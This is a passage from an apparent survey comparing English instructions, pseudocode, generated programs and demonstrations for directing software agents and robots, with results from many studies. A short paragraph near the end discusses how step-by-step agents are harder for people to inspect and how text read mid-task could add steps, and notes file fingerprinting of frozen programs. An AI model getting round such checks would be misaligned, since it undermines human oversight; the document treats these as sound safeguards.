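In *PGPO* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote itself a plan before starting a household task in a text-based simulation. The plan was either in English or in pseudocode, which looks like code but doesn't have to run. For heating an apple, one step was "take the apple" in the English plan and `take(object_name, location)` in the pseudocode plan, with a separate note that the object was an apple. No interpreter ran the pseudocode, so the agent had to follow either kind of plan itself as it chose each action.

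Cao and colleagues trained four models with pseudocode plans and with English plans, then tested them on familiar household tasks, unfamiliar household tasks and online shopping. Pseudocode did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, including all four on unfamiliar household tasks. The researchers think this is because pseudocode separates the general method from details specific to one task, such as an apple. In a later test of one model with further training, switching from pseudocode to English plans reduced success on unfamiliar household tasks from 76.9% to 71.6%, a difference of seven tasks out of 134.

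Making the plans more formal helped only up to a point. All four models did worse with plans in full Python than with pseudocode, and in five of eight comparisons they did worse than with no plan at all. The Python plan for heating an apple listed almost every place in the kitchen where the apple might be. *DuET* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different task, predicting a program's output. A small language model did better with moderately abstract pseudocode than with pseudocode that spelled out every detail.

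*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) varied the formality of instructions written in English. The task was to act as a maths tutor for a young child. The tutor lets the child choose easy or hard problems, asks a question, marks the answer and offers "MORE" at the same difficulty or a "CHANGE". The least formal version, level 1, describes this in a few sentences. Level 4 has a separate numbered list for each difficulty, tells the tutor when to wait, puts words like "MUST" in capitals and ends with a list of critical rules.

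Jin ran each version 20 times on each of three models, using a script of 21 turns. The score is the share of turns completed before the first mistake.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

ChatGPT-5 did much worse at level 4 because it rejected "more" when the instructions said "MORE". The child in the script first types "more" on turn 6, so a run that failed there would score 6/21, or 0.29. Most human tutors would accept the lower-case word. But one of the critical rules told the model to ask again after any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE", so it was arguably following its instructions too literally.

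The levels also contain different information. Level 1 has no instruction to mark the answer, and only level 4 has one for handling an unclear reply from the child, such as "yes". The script tests both behaviors, so some of the improvement at higher levels may come from fuller instructions rather than greater formality.

### Procedures for working agents

Most agents that use software tools still get their procedures as prose. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (2026) describes agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tool calls, as mainly text documents. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that these documents take up a lot of a model's input, can be ambiguous about when a skill applies, and contain procedures that can't be verified before the agent runs them.

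Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, compared prose with programs on 125 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. In 86 of them, the agent should refuse the customer's request because a condition isn't met, such as having an account. Six language models received the procedures in three forms: the benchmark's official prose, pseudocode placed in the prompt as text, and the same pseudocode run by software that showed the model only the part it was working on. The third form reduced the instructions in view from about 10,000 characters to about 570.

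In the third version, the language model still talks to the customer, uses the bank's tools and judges whether each condition holds. It reports the result to the software, which then shows the next part. The software records actions taken out of order but does not block them.

| Model | Prose | Pseudocode as text | Pseudocode run by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
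| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Pseudocode as text never did worse than prose, and it did clearly better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. But Yu and colleagues' pseudocode also explains how to check each condition and puts login steps before the checks that need them. When they tested the code format separately from this extra content, it lowered a weak model's score by 12.8 points. This may be partly because the pseudocode used Chinese for its structural words. With English words, the loss was 5.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

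Running the pseudocode helped strong models and harmed weak ones. Across seven kinds of service, one strong model succeeded on 58 tasks only with the software and on 19 only with the plain text. For another, the numbers were 75 and 31. GPT-4o-mini lost 26.4 points on the bank tasks. Yu and colleagues found that weak models could work out where they were in a procedure when asked, but did not reliably keep track on their own. The software depends on the model to report each step, which gives a weak model an additional task. Sun and colleagues' interpreter avoids this problem because fixed code moves it from line to line.

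For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, switching from prose to pseudocode text added 16.0 points, and running the pseudocode added another 6.4. In the grid world, nearly all the gain came from running the program. The extra content in the pseudocode may explain some of this difference. Strong language models can also follow much of a procedure's control flow on their own, so an interpreter adds less.

In *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, Shu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a plan's format separately from the effect of how the plan was executed. They used 20 tasks that combined several skills to produce things like documents, slides and videos. Each task's plan specified which skills had to finish before others could start and which results to pass on. In two conditions, an agent received the plan in its prompt, either as prose or as a formal graph. In the third, software ran the graph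 and called the language model for each skill. Another language model then compared the finished products in pairs, without knowing which system had made them.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the version run by software scored 0.658 against the graph in the prompt (95% confidence interval 0.575 to 0.742), where 0.5 is a tie. The software version also scored above 0.5 against prose with both language models tested, but those intervals included 0.5. This small lead over prose may partly reflect missing information, because the prose did not specify which text to pass from one skill to the next. The plans had no loops or branches, so the experiment tests order and hand-offs rather than the control flow that Zhang and colleagues' models handled poorly.

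### Dijkstra's objection

The best-known argument against programming in ordinary language comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978). His *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* responded to people who found formal languages a burden and wanted machines to understand their native language. They accepted that this would make machines more complicated, but expected it to make life easier for people.

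Dijkstra doubted that natural-language instructions would make machines easier to use. He argued that communication itself takes work, so changing how people communicate with a machine can change the total amount of work as well as how it is divided. A looser way of communicating can leave both sides with more to do. He thought the history of mathematics supported this, since the field advanced when people replaced words with carefully designed symbols, which let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius.

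Dijkstra thought formal languages have this effect because a text has to satisfy only a few simple rules to be legitimate, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense. For example, the grammar of the grid-world language allows `mine` to take only gold, wood or iron, so an interpreter can reject `mine(River)` before the agent moves. By contrast, he thought native languages feel natural because they make it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious."

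He did not think formal languages prevented every mistake, because a machine would still carry out a nonsensical instruction if it was correctly written. In the grid world, for example, a program whose first step is `sell(Gold)` is grammatically valid even if the agent has no gold.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Language models now follow long English instructions, which counts against his prediction about making such machines. His prediction about using them has held up better. People who want reliable behaviour from a language model often write numbered steps, fixed commands and rules for exceptions, as Jin did in the tutoring instructions. Dijkstra guessed that if people had only ever instructed computers in native languages, computer scientists would have spent much of their effort getting from there to a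 usable formal system.

### The case for ordinary language

The simplest reply to Dijkstra is that most people cannot write programs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that English is more accessible and intuitive for people without programming experience. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) worked with goals that video game testers had written informally. They note that requiring a formal language, such as the planning language PDDL, would exclude non-experts. Even people who can write code may not find it worth the time for a task they will give only once.

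Natural-language instructions also work better in situations their author did not foresee. These can be as minor as a child typing "more" in lower case. A more serious example comes from Yu and colleagues, whose software does not block actions because customers change their minds during a conversation and the information needed to approve a request can arrive in several acceptable orders. A program that required one order would sometimes stop an agent from doing the right thing, and the agent would have no way to recover.

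This tolerance depends on how well the listener understands what the speaker wants. A model that can recognise "more" as "MORE" can also decide that a required check is unnecessary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 70.4% of the bank tasks with prose instructions. Skipping a check in those tasks can mean approving a request the bank should refuse, which is harder to tolerate than a mistake in tidying a room.

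Some systems therefore combine programs with natural language. *RunAgent* (2026) lets people write each step in ordinary English but reserves a few keywords for control, such as one that repeats a step for every item in a list. This makes the notation simpler for people but the interpreter more complicated, because it has to recognise the keywords and work out what the English around them means.

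Shu and colleagues propose putting a requirement in the program if it has to hold across several steps, refers to something specific, and can be checked by software without judging the quality of the work. "Finish the bridge before mining the gold" meets all three conditions. They would leave "Choose the strongest evidence" in English for the language model to interpret, because software can't check it without judging the evidence.

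## What do programs offer over demonstrations, and what do they miss?

In the recording of the river task, the agent collects wood, builds a bridge, mines two pieces of gold and stops. Someone who watched it might write the river program, but each of these programs fits the recording equally well:

```
# A: mine gold only if there is a river
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
    while env[Gold] > 0:
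        mine(Gold)

# B: always build a bridge
mine(Wood)
build_bridge()
while env[Gold] > 0:
    mine(Gold)

# C: mine exactly two pieces of gold
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
loop(2):
    mine(Gold)
```

The four programs differ only on other maps:

| Program | River, three gold | No river, two gold | No river, three gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| River program | mines all three | mines both | mines all three |
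| A | mines all three | does nothing | does nothing |
| B | mines all three | gets wood, then stalls | gets wood, then stalls |
| C | mines two | mines both | mines two |

One more recording, on a map with no river and three pieces of gold, would distinguish these four candidates, but the demonstrator has to know to make it. Ten more recordings with a river and two pieces of gold would not help, and a demonstrator who can work out which map to use has already thought of the conditions the program needs. There are also other candidates, such as `while agent[Gold] < 2`, which has the same effect as `loop(2)` unless the agent starts with some gold.

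A robot policy can pick up the wrong rule in the same way. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household task in which a robot must reach for one of two paperback books. In the training recordings, the requested book was always on the same side. When the researchers kept a familiar layout but asked for the other book, the policy went for the wrong one in 79.7% of runs. They then added an opening movement to each recording that started equally far from both books. This reduced wrong choices to 43.5%, but the task completion rate stayed at 10.1%. A program would state which book to reach for, but the robot would still have to identify it.

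Recordings also take time to make. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for two-armed robots, including 18 tasks on physical machines. Operators recorded 100 runs of each physical task, a total of 17.9 hours of movement, not counting the time to set up each run. People then inspected every run.

Programs also make tasks easier to change, because a person can often do it by editing one line. Making the same change to a policy learned from recordings could require new recordings and more training. Cook and colleagues trained language models on code and found that it can also take the place of many worked examples.

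Sun and colleagues argued for programs over demonstrations when they introduced the Program Guided Agent, but their experiments compare programs only with English.

### Skills that are easier to show

A line like `mine(Gold)` can be short because a trained policy handles the details, which are simple in the grid world. On a physical robot, the equivalent might be picking up a strawberry, which depends on how hard the fingers squeeze, their exact angle and how slippery the surface is. Most people can pick up a strawberry but couldn't write down these numbers. But they can guide a robot's arms through the movement while cameras record it.

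A demonstration can also reveal a condition that the programmer missed. If the agent and all the gold were on the same side of the river, a person would walk straight to the gold instead of building the bridge that the river program requires. The grid-world language has no condition for which side the gold is on, so someone would have to extend it before writing a program that matched the demonstration.

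Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, tested how far code can go without any demonstrated skills. They had GPT-6 Astra control RoboDojo's simulated robot by writing short pieces of Python, looking at the results and then writing more. The code could locate objects, move the arms and work the grippers, but it had no ready-made command for grasping or placing. This agent averaged 51.6% success, compared with 32.3% for the top entry on RoboDojo's public leaderboard in October 2026. On some tasks, though, systems with trained policies were far ahead:

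| Task | Code written by GPT-6 Astra | Best leaderboard entry |
|---|---|---|
| Press buttons a given number of times | 0% | 96.0% |
| Build a tower from blocks and boards | 2.0% | 83.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 8.0% | 67.3% |
| Insert and turn a key | 0% | 39.3% |

The first row is surprising because a `loop` is well suited to counting. Si and colleagues did not analyse the failures one by one, but they note that the agent received no signal showing whether a press had worked. Better tools might solve this problem without demonstrations. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents with a ready-made procedure for placing blocks and pressing buttons solved a block-swapping task in 19 of 20 runs, while the agent that Si and colleagues tested never solved it. Pouring and key insertion make a stronger case for demonstrations because they depend on continuous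 adjustment or a very tight fit.

### Inferring a program from demonstrations

A person can also record a demonstration of a task and have software write the program from it. The software first has to divide the recording into subtasks, for example by recognising `up, up, mine (wood)` as `mine(Wood)`. It then has to work out the control flow, which is harder because many programs can fit the same recording. A common solution is to choose the shortest program that fits, but here that would favour a program like B, which leaves out the `if`.

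Researchers were inferring programs from demonstrations before language models could write useful code. In *Neural Program Synthesis from Diverse Demonstration Videos* (2018), Sun, Noh and colleagues gave a neural network several recordings of the same hidden program, each from a different starting state. The network combined information from the recordings to write a program with conditions and loops. Different starting states can make the program take different branches, but the network has little evidence about a branch that no recording includes.

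For VirtualHome, Puig and colleagues tried to infer a program from a single video. They divided each simulated video into two-second clips and trained one network to predict the action and objects in each clip. A second network used these predictions to write the program one step at a time. It first learned to copy reference programs, then trained with the reward

r = r_LCS + 0.1 · r_sim.

r_LCS is the number of steps that the two programs share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer program. For example, if the network left "sit" out of the five-step program for watching television, r_LCS would be 4/5. The other term, r_sim, is 1 if the simulator can run the program and 0 if it can't.

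The programs averaged 0.53 on the step-matching score in homes that the network had seen during training, but only 0.24 in new homes. The simulator could run 22.4% of them. A version that worked from written descriptions of similar activities averaged 0.74, and 39.8% of its programs ran, so reading the video was a large part of the difficulty. The task was easier than inferring the river program because VirtualHome's programs are plain sequences of steps, with no conditions to infer.

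Language models can now do some of this work, as the AI agents in *Encore* did with limited success. Programs can also produce demonstrations, as in SUN, where program-guided controllers made the recordings that camera-based policies learned from.

### Comparing robots on the same tests

Chen, Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 14 simulated household tasks with instructions such as "reach the second tool from the left". They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations. They also had language models write a Python program for each task and revise it over 10 practice episodes, after which the program was fixed. They tested both kinds of system on the same 469 episodes, which had new arrangements of objects and reversed the spatial relation used in training, for example from left to right.

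| System | Completed the task | Went for the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| VLA trained on demonstrations | 27.9% | 38.2% |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Program by GPT-6 | 47.3% | 23.0% |
| Program by Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 7.2% |

The result depends heavily on which model writes the program. Programs by the three large models beat the VLA, while programs by the two small models rarely finished a task. The small models' low rate of wrong targets is no advantage, because the robot usually ended the episode without committing to any target.

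The VLA was built on Qwen3.5-4B, which was much more useful as the basis of a demonstration-trained policy than as a programmer, so the comparison does not show that programs are better at every model size. The programs could also call separate perception models, and the models that wrote them received feedback on whether the practice runs succeeded.

Much of the VLA's trouble was identifying the target. A version trained to act on images with a dot on the correct object completed 44.8% of the tasks, close to the best programs. But the dot's position came from the simulator, which a physical robot would not have.

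The VLA did even worse in another test that kept a training layout but changed the instruction. It went for the wrong target in 70.0% of these episodes and completed 10.0%. In one case, the correct target was the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but the robot reached for a bag of chips that had been the target in training. The researchers ran the programs only on the new arrangements, so the results don't show whether code would avoid this mistake.

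RoboDojo's leaderboard provides evidence from more systems. Twelve of its tasks run half the time in a standard scene and half in a randomised one, which changes the background, lighting, clutter and task objects as well as the layout. Ge and colleagues report that, on the leaderboard of 23 September 2026, policies trained on robot data kept a median of 12–16% of their standard-scene success in the randomised scenes. GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot training, kept 87%.

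However, a system can keep more of its success when scenes are randomised without succeeding more often overall. Across standard and randomised scenes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 30.5% of runs on these tasks, and the top-ranked trained policy in October succeeded in 29.5%. If a policy with that 29.5% average kept 14% of its success in randomised scenes, it would succeed in about 52% of standard scenes and 7% of randomised ones. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives about 33% and 28%. A trained policy may therefore be the better choice where the surroundings stay the same.

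GPT-6 Astra's entry did not follow a program either. It looked at the camera images, called a tool to move the gripper to one position, and looked again before choosing the next call. The 87% is therefore evidence about a model that can reconsider after every movement, not about instructions with fixed control flow.

Si and colleagues tested an agent that used the same model but wrote code, and it succeeded in 45.8% of runs on these 12 tasks. The agent also had a better tool for locating objects and used more reasoning, so code may not explain the whole improvement.

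That agent's lead over trained policies is largest on tasks with no demonstrations to learn from. On the eight tasks for which RoboDojo provides no demonstrations, the code-writing agent succeeded in 64.0% of runs and the leading trained policy in 4.1%. On eight precision tasks with 100 demonstrations each, their scores were 37.3% and 35.2%. The eight tasks without demonstrations account for more than half of the agent's overall lead.

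Code also outperformed trained policies on *RoboLab-120*, a benchmark of robot tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports 85.6% success for a system in which Gemini 4 Argon controls the arm through Python, while the strongest trained policy on the leaderboard scored 51.0%.

### Combining code with trained skills

Code and demonstrations can also handle different parts of the same task. Si and colleagues tested this in simulated kitchens by giving their agent a VLA that its code could call. On single-skill tasks, the agent succeeded 86.7% of the time with the VLA and 65.6% without it. On longer tasks, the rates were 39.4% and 20.0%. But on a set of two-armed tasks, the VLA made almost no difference (69.2% with it and 68.8% without).

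*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats a VLA as one skill in a small library and leaves its training unchanged. A language model chooses between this skill and ordinary commands for moving the arm, turning the wrist and working the gripper. It might move the gripper near a milk carton, have the VLA grasp it, and then use ordinary commands to carry and release the carton. If the grasp fails, the language model can reposition the arm and call the VLA again.

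They used either Codex or Claude Code, two coding agents, to choose the commands:

| Test | VLA alone | With Codex | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro: changed instructions or positions | 50.0% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| RoboCasa365: kitchen tasks | 30.0% | 57.2% | 48.8% |
| RoboTwin: two arms, randomised scenes | 50.4% | 58.0% | 58.4% |

The VLA alone succeeded 95.3% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, which it had learned from, and adding Claude Code raised this only to 96.0%. Claude Code helped mainly when the tasks changed. When the instruction changed, the VLA alone often repeated what it had done in training, and when the layout changed, it could carry an object to where the destination used to be.

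Much of the improvement also depended on practice. Before most of the tests, the agent practiced on one example of each task, which it could restart, and saved a successful sequence of commands. Without these saved commands, Claude Code succeeded on 79.0% of one group of LIBERO-Pro tasks when the instruction changed, compared with 45.0% for the VLA alone. When object positions changed, it succeeded on only 31.0%, compared with 42.0% for the VLA. Claude Code could redirect the robot to a new target without practice, but it needed practice to handle the new positions well.

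*Stage by Stage* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows more frequent switching between the VLA and code. GPT-6 Astra divides a task into stages, each with an instruction for the VLA and a condition that shows when the stage is complete. Within a stage, the VLA might grasp an object before code moves it to a calculated position. After at most 40 movement steps, GPT-6 Astra checks the scene and decides whether to continue, go to the next stage or start a recovery stage.

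Three setups were each run 80 times on kitchen tasks that were not in the VLA's training. Code alone succeeded in 13 runs (16.25%), the VLA without code in 36 (45.0%), and the two together in 43 (53.75%), so adding code to the VLA gained seven runs. GPT-6 Astra still directed the robot in the version without code. The same VLA scored 32.1% without a planner in a separate evaluation, so planning may have helped more than code did.

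A weaker planner can remove the benefit. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the combined system succeeded in only 27.5% of runs. With a weaker VLA, the system relied more on code, which accounted for 51.7% of the periods in which the robot made progress, compared with 30.0% with the stronger VLA.

The researchers also tried requiring either code or the VLA to handle each subtask from start to finish. Success fell to 36.25%, which they attribute to the system being unable to switch between them mid-subtask. But this version used code in only two of the 80 runs. It was almost a VLA-only system, yet it did worse than the VLA-only version, so chance or some other effect of the restriction may explain part of the drop.

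In both systems, a language model decides what to do next while the robot is working. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also built a version called Flash Mode, which is closer to the Program Guided Agent. It takes the commands from a successful run, updates the positions to match the new scene, and runs the commands in the same order. It also checks grasps and allows a limited number of retries, and the VLA still handles skills such as grasping.

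Flash Mode succeeded in 581 of 800 LIBERO-Pro runs, or 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the best procedure for each task using the same runs they reported. They recommend Flash Mode only for simple tasks whose steps always come in the same order. If the robot needs a new subgoal or an unplanned recovery, a language model has to take over.

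## Who writes the program when people speak ordinary language?

In RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra received tasks in English and wrote the Python that moved the simulated arms. This arrangement, called code-as-policy, removes the main practical objection to programs because the person doesn't need to know a formal language, but it also means that the person hasn't written the program the robot follows.

### From choosing procedures to writing code

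In the first systems of this kind, the model wrote very little. Zhou, Yin and Neubig (2021) called their approach "procedures as programs" in *Hierarchical Control of Situated Agents through Natural Language*. A person wrote a library of Python functions for a simulated household robot. The function for picking up an object, for example, sends the robot to the object, checks whether it is inside something closed, such as a fridge, and if so has the robot open the door first. A neural network called the planner read a request such as "heat an egg" and chose which functions to call. Other networks judged whether the conditions in the functions were true, much like the Program Guided Agent's perception module.

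The household library had ten functions, and a graduate student wrote it in about two hours. An early version didn't close a laptop before picking it up, and one extra function call fixed this. Zhou and colleagues compared the system with a network that predicted one low-level action at a time. In scenes unlike those in training, the system with the library completed 11.7% of tasks and the low-level network completed 5.6%. When the simulator told both exactly where each object was, the scores rose to 51.3% and 36.4%.

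The planner chose the right functions for 80% of requests, and most of its mistakes came from rare words, such as "soak" in a request to soak a plate. This is an early measurement of translation error, in which the program does not match the request. Programs with the wrong functions were still valid, but they carried out a different task.

A year later, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write the functions' code as well. They used an early OpenAI model called Codex, a name that now belongs to a coding agent. The prompt listed the functions the robot already had and gave a few example commands with code for each. A new command went in as a comment, and the model wrote the code beneath it. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", they give a program that looks like this with simpler names:

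```
while not between_fingers(can):
    reach(can)
close_fingers()
x, y, z = gripper_position()
move_to(x, y + 0.1, z)
open_fingers()
```

The first line calls a perception function to check whether the can is in the gripper. While it isn't, the second line moves the gripper to the can. The third closes the gripper, and the fourth stores the gripper's position as three coordinates. The fifth moves the gripper 0.1 metres to the right without changing the other two coordinates, and the last opens it.

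This code shows details that the request left open. The height, `z`, stays the same, so the robot slides the can along the table instead of lifting it. The code doesn't check that the gripper still holds the can after closing. "A bit" becomes exactly ten centimetres. In other examples, "toward the left" became 0.3, and "do it again but faster" doubled the robot's speed from 0.1 to 0.2. These are sensible guesses, but ten centimetres would be wrong for someone who wanted the can moved by two.

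When the model's code called a function that didn't exist, the system prompted the model to write it. This raised the model's score on 37 robot-themed coding problems from 81% to 95%. Before any program ran, software rejected code that imported modules or could run hidden text as code. These checks limit what a program can do to the computer, but they can't detect when the model has misunderstood a request.

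Liang and colleagues tested generated code on a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls. On multi-step tasks with new instructions and new objects, the code succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 64% for a language model that planned in English and 0% for a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar tasks that needed spatial precision, the trained policy succeeded in 97.3% of trials and the code in 89.3%. The researchers assumed every request was feasible and admitted that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori."

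The same month, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, added checks to the generated programs. Their prompt listed the available actions and objects, gave three example programs, and ended with the name of a new function for the model to fill in. In the plan for putting salmon in the microwave, the robot checks that it is close to the salmon and, if not, goes to find it. Before putting the salmon in, the robot checks that the microwave is open and opens it if it is closed.

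Singh and colleagues ran ten VirtualHome tasks five times each with GPT-3. The full method, which included checks and comments explaining each step, reached every goal in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 28% without the checks and to 18% without the checks or comments. When GPT-3 was given example plans in plain English instead, no run succeeded. Those plans also lacked checks and comments, so the difference between 18% and zero is the closest thing here to a test of format alone. The checks relied on the language model to determine from a description of the scene whether each condition held.

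### How much the supplied functions matter

Generated programs can be short when someone has already written functions for actions such as stacking one object on another. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the programs' success comes from such functions. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials of each task in every setting.

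In the easiest setting, the models had human-designed functions and exact object positions from the simulator. The next setting replaced the exact positions with real perception software. After that, the models had only basic functions, such as outlining a named object in an image or working out the joint angles for a gripper position. In the hardest setting, they also lost the examples of how to use those functions. Average success fell at each stage. Crashes account for only part of the drop, so many programs ran without errors but still failed the task.

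Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs with the same basic functions, and their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that when it had to write a program in one attempt. But the researchers, who each had at least two years of experience programming robots, could run and debug their programs until they worked, so the 88.5% shows what the functions make possible rather than how well an expert's first draft would do.

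Human-designed functions also limit what a program can express. A model given basic functions can write its own backup plan for finding an object when the first method fails, but it can't if a single ready-made function handles the whole search.

Letting models see their program's printed output and error messages, then write more code, helped most of them. Adding camera images directly made results worse than text feedback alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have had little training in combining code with pictures of physical work. Models did better when, instead of images, they received a separate vision-language model's description of what had changed and whether the task looked finished. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions than it had in a single attempt using human-designed ones.

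The agent CaP-Agent0 combines these findings with nine reusable functions taken from earlier successful programs, and it merges several draft programs into one at each turn. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, although it could revise its code during a trial while the human-written programs stayed fixed.

They then compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on 30 LIBERO-Pro tasks. Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time. The table averages the results for the third VLA and for CaP-Agent0 over three groups of tasks.

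| System | Objects swapped | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 25% | 1% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 20% | 16% |

Neither system was close to reliable. Writing code helped when the robot had to do something new with familiar objects, such as putting the frying pan on the stove instead of the moka pot, but not when the objects had moved.

Newer models have superseded the best ones in these tests, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the measured gap between models and human programmers is out of date. The problem with images may also have eased. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents control a simulated two-armed robot from ordinary camera images, without depth sensors, object detectors or ready-made grasps. Nine combinations of model and surrounding software attempted each of 25 tasks three times. Success ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, and the best combination,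 GPT-6 Astra in Codex, solved 22 of the tasks at least once.

### Writing the whole program first, or deciding after each step

A language model can write a complete program before the robot moves, or it can choose one step, look at the result and choose the next. Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches on RoboDojo with a system called URAI. In URAI, one agent first writes a set of tools that each carry out a complete motion. The pick-and-place tool, for example, approaches an object, grasps it, carries it, puts it down and withdraws. The tools then stay fixed while a second agent uses them.

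In one version, the second agent inspected the scene, previewed some motions and wrote a single program that called the tools. The program could branch on the values the tools returned, but it ran without the model. In the other version, the agent called one tool at a time and inspected the scene again before choosing the next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each tried both versions on five tasks, with five episodes per task.

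| Task | Program written in advance | Decision after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Swap two blocks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stack three blocks | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All tasks | 12 of 50 (24%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

Half of the difference comes from the block-swapping task, in which the robot uses a spare mat to exchange two blocks and presses a button after every move. The order of the moves is always the same, so deciding after each call probably helped the agent respond to where the blocks had ended up, rather than work out what to do next. Ten episodes per task are too few to rank the tasks, but the overall result is fairly clear. In 17 of the 50 matched pairs, only the agent that decided after each call succeeded, while in one pair only the program written in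 advance did.

The tools were good enough for much higher scores. A person using them through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, while agents that chose their next step after each call succeeded in 53% across the four models Ge and colleagues tested.

This flexibility makes the agent harder to inspect in advance. When the whole program exists before the robot moves, someone can read it, reject it or try it in simulation. A fixed plan can also prevent text the agent reads during the task from adding steps. When the agent chooses its next call only after the previous one finishes, a person can read the tools' code beforehand but can't know the order in which the agent will use them. URAI can show the planned motion for a call before the robot moves, so a person could approve each call. But they would have to stay for the whole task and approve early calls without knowing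 the later ones.

A program written in advance can do much better if the agent has practised first. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for eight tasks on a physical two-armed robot, including plugging in a charger and packing shoes in a box. It could run drafts on the robot, test ideas in simulation and ask a person to guide the arms through a movement. People could reset the scene up to ten times per task. The programs then stayed fixed and ran without any model or person making decisions, succeeding in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%).

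The tasks and robots differ from those in URAI, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that URAI's advance programs failed partly because the agents had no chance to run and fix them. *Embodied First Exam*, a large set of simulated robot tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence that retries help. On 391 hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time when it had only the robot's sensors and one try. Giving the model the exact state of every object raised the success rate to 45%, and letting it reset the scene raised the rate to 53%.

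Practice supplies physical details that the request leaves out. "Insert the charger" doesn't specify where to grip the plug, how to turn it or how to approach the socket. The charger program written with only text advice succeeded in 60% of trials. The one written with recordings of a person guiding the robot's arms as well succeeded in 86.7%, and the one written with simulation also available on request succeeded in 100%. When an agent had demonstrations but refined its program only in simulation, the program never worked on the real robot. It failed to grasp the plug, perhaps because the simulated camera images were cleaner than real ones. Each condition had only one development run, so luck may explain some of these differences.

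### Freezing a program for reuse

A program that will run many times can be worth testing formally before anyone uses it. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, did this for seven simulated tasks on cluttered tables. A coding agent wrote a program and revised it on practice layouts. The researchers then froze the program, drew 100 test layouts, and ran it on them. To pass, it had to succeed at least 95 times without the safety monitor ever stopping the robot.

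Seven programs passed, covering four of the seven tasks, and five of them were first drafts. None of the 18 attempts at the other three tasks passed. On the hardest task, programs succeeded in 78 to 95 of the 100 runs, but the safety monitor stopped the robot 3 to 16 times. Even 100 runs without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3.6%.

Bai and colleagues reran three of the frozen programs on new layouts without any language model, and 148 of 150 runs succeeded. Each program that passed as a first draft cost between $4.29 and $8.22 to write. Including failed attempts, the average cost was $55 per frozen program. The researchers did not run a model that controls the robot directly for comparison, so they could not say how many uses would recover that cost.

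Freezing the programs also makes inspecting them more worthwhile, since one careful reading covers every later run. This works only if the programs don't change after the reading, so Bai and colleagues record a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets software check for changes before every run.

Agents do not always write a program that someone could freeze. In *Embodied First Exam*, they could control the robot directly, write code to do it or train a policy. When the simulation paused while they thought, as it did in the standard tests, 61% of the sampled attempts used direct control, in which the agent sent a short batch of actions, checked the sensors and then chose the next batch. When the simulation kept running, 97% of attempts used a program, presumably because the agent could not think fast enough to choose every movement. A person who expects to read the program may therefore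 find that the agent didn't write one, especially if it had plenty of time to think.

### Whether agents recognise their own failures

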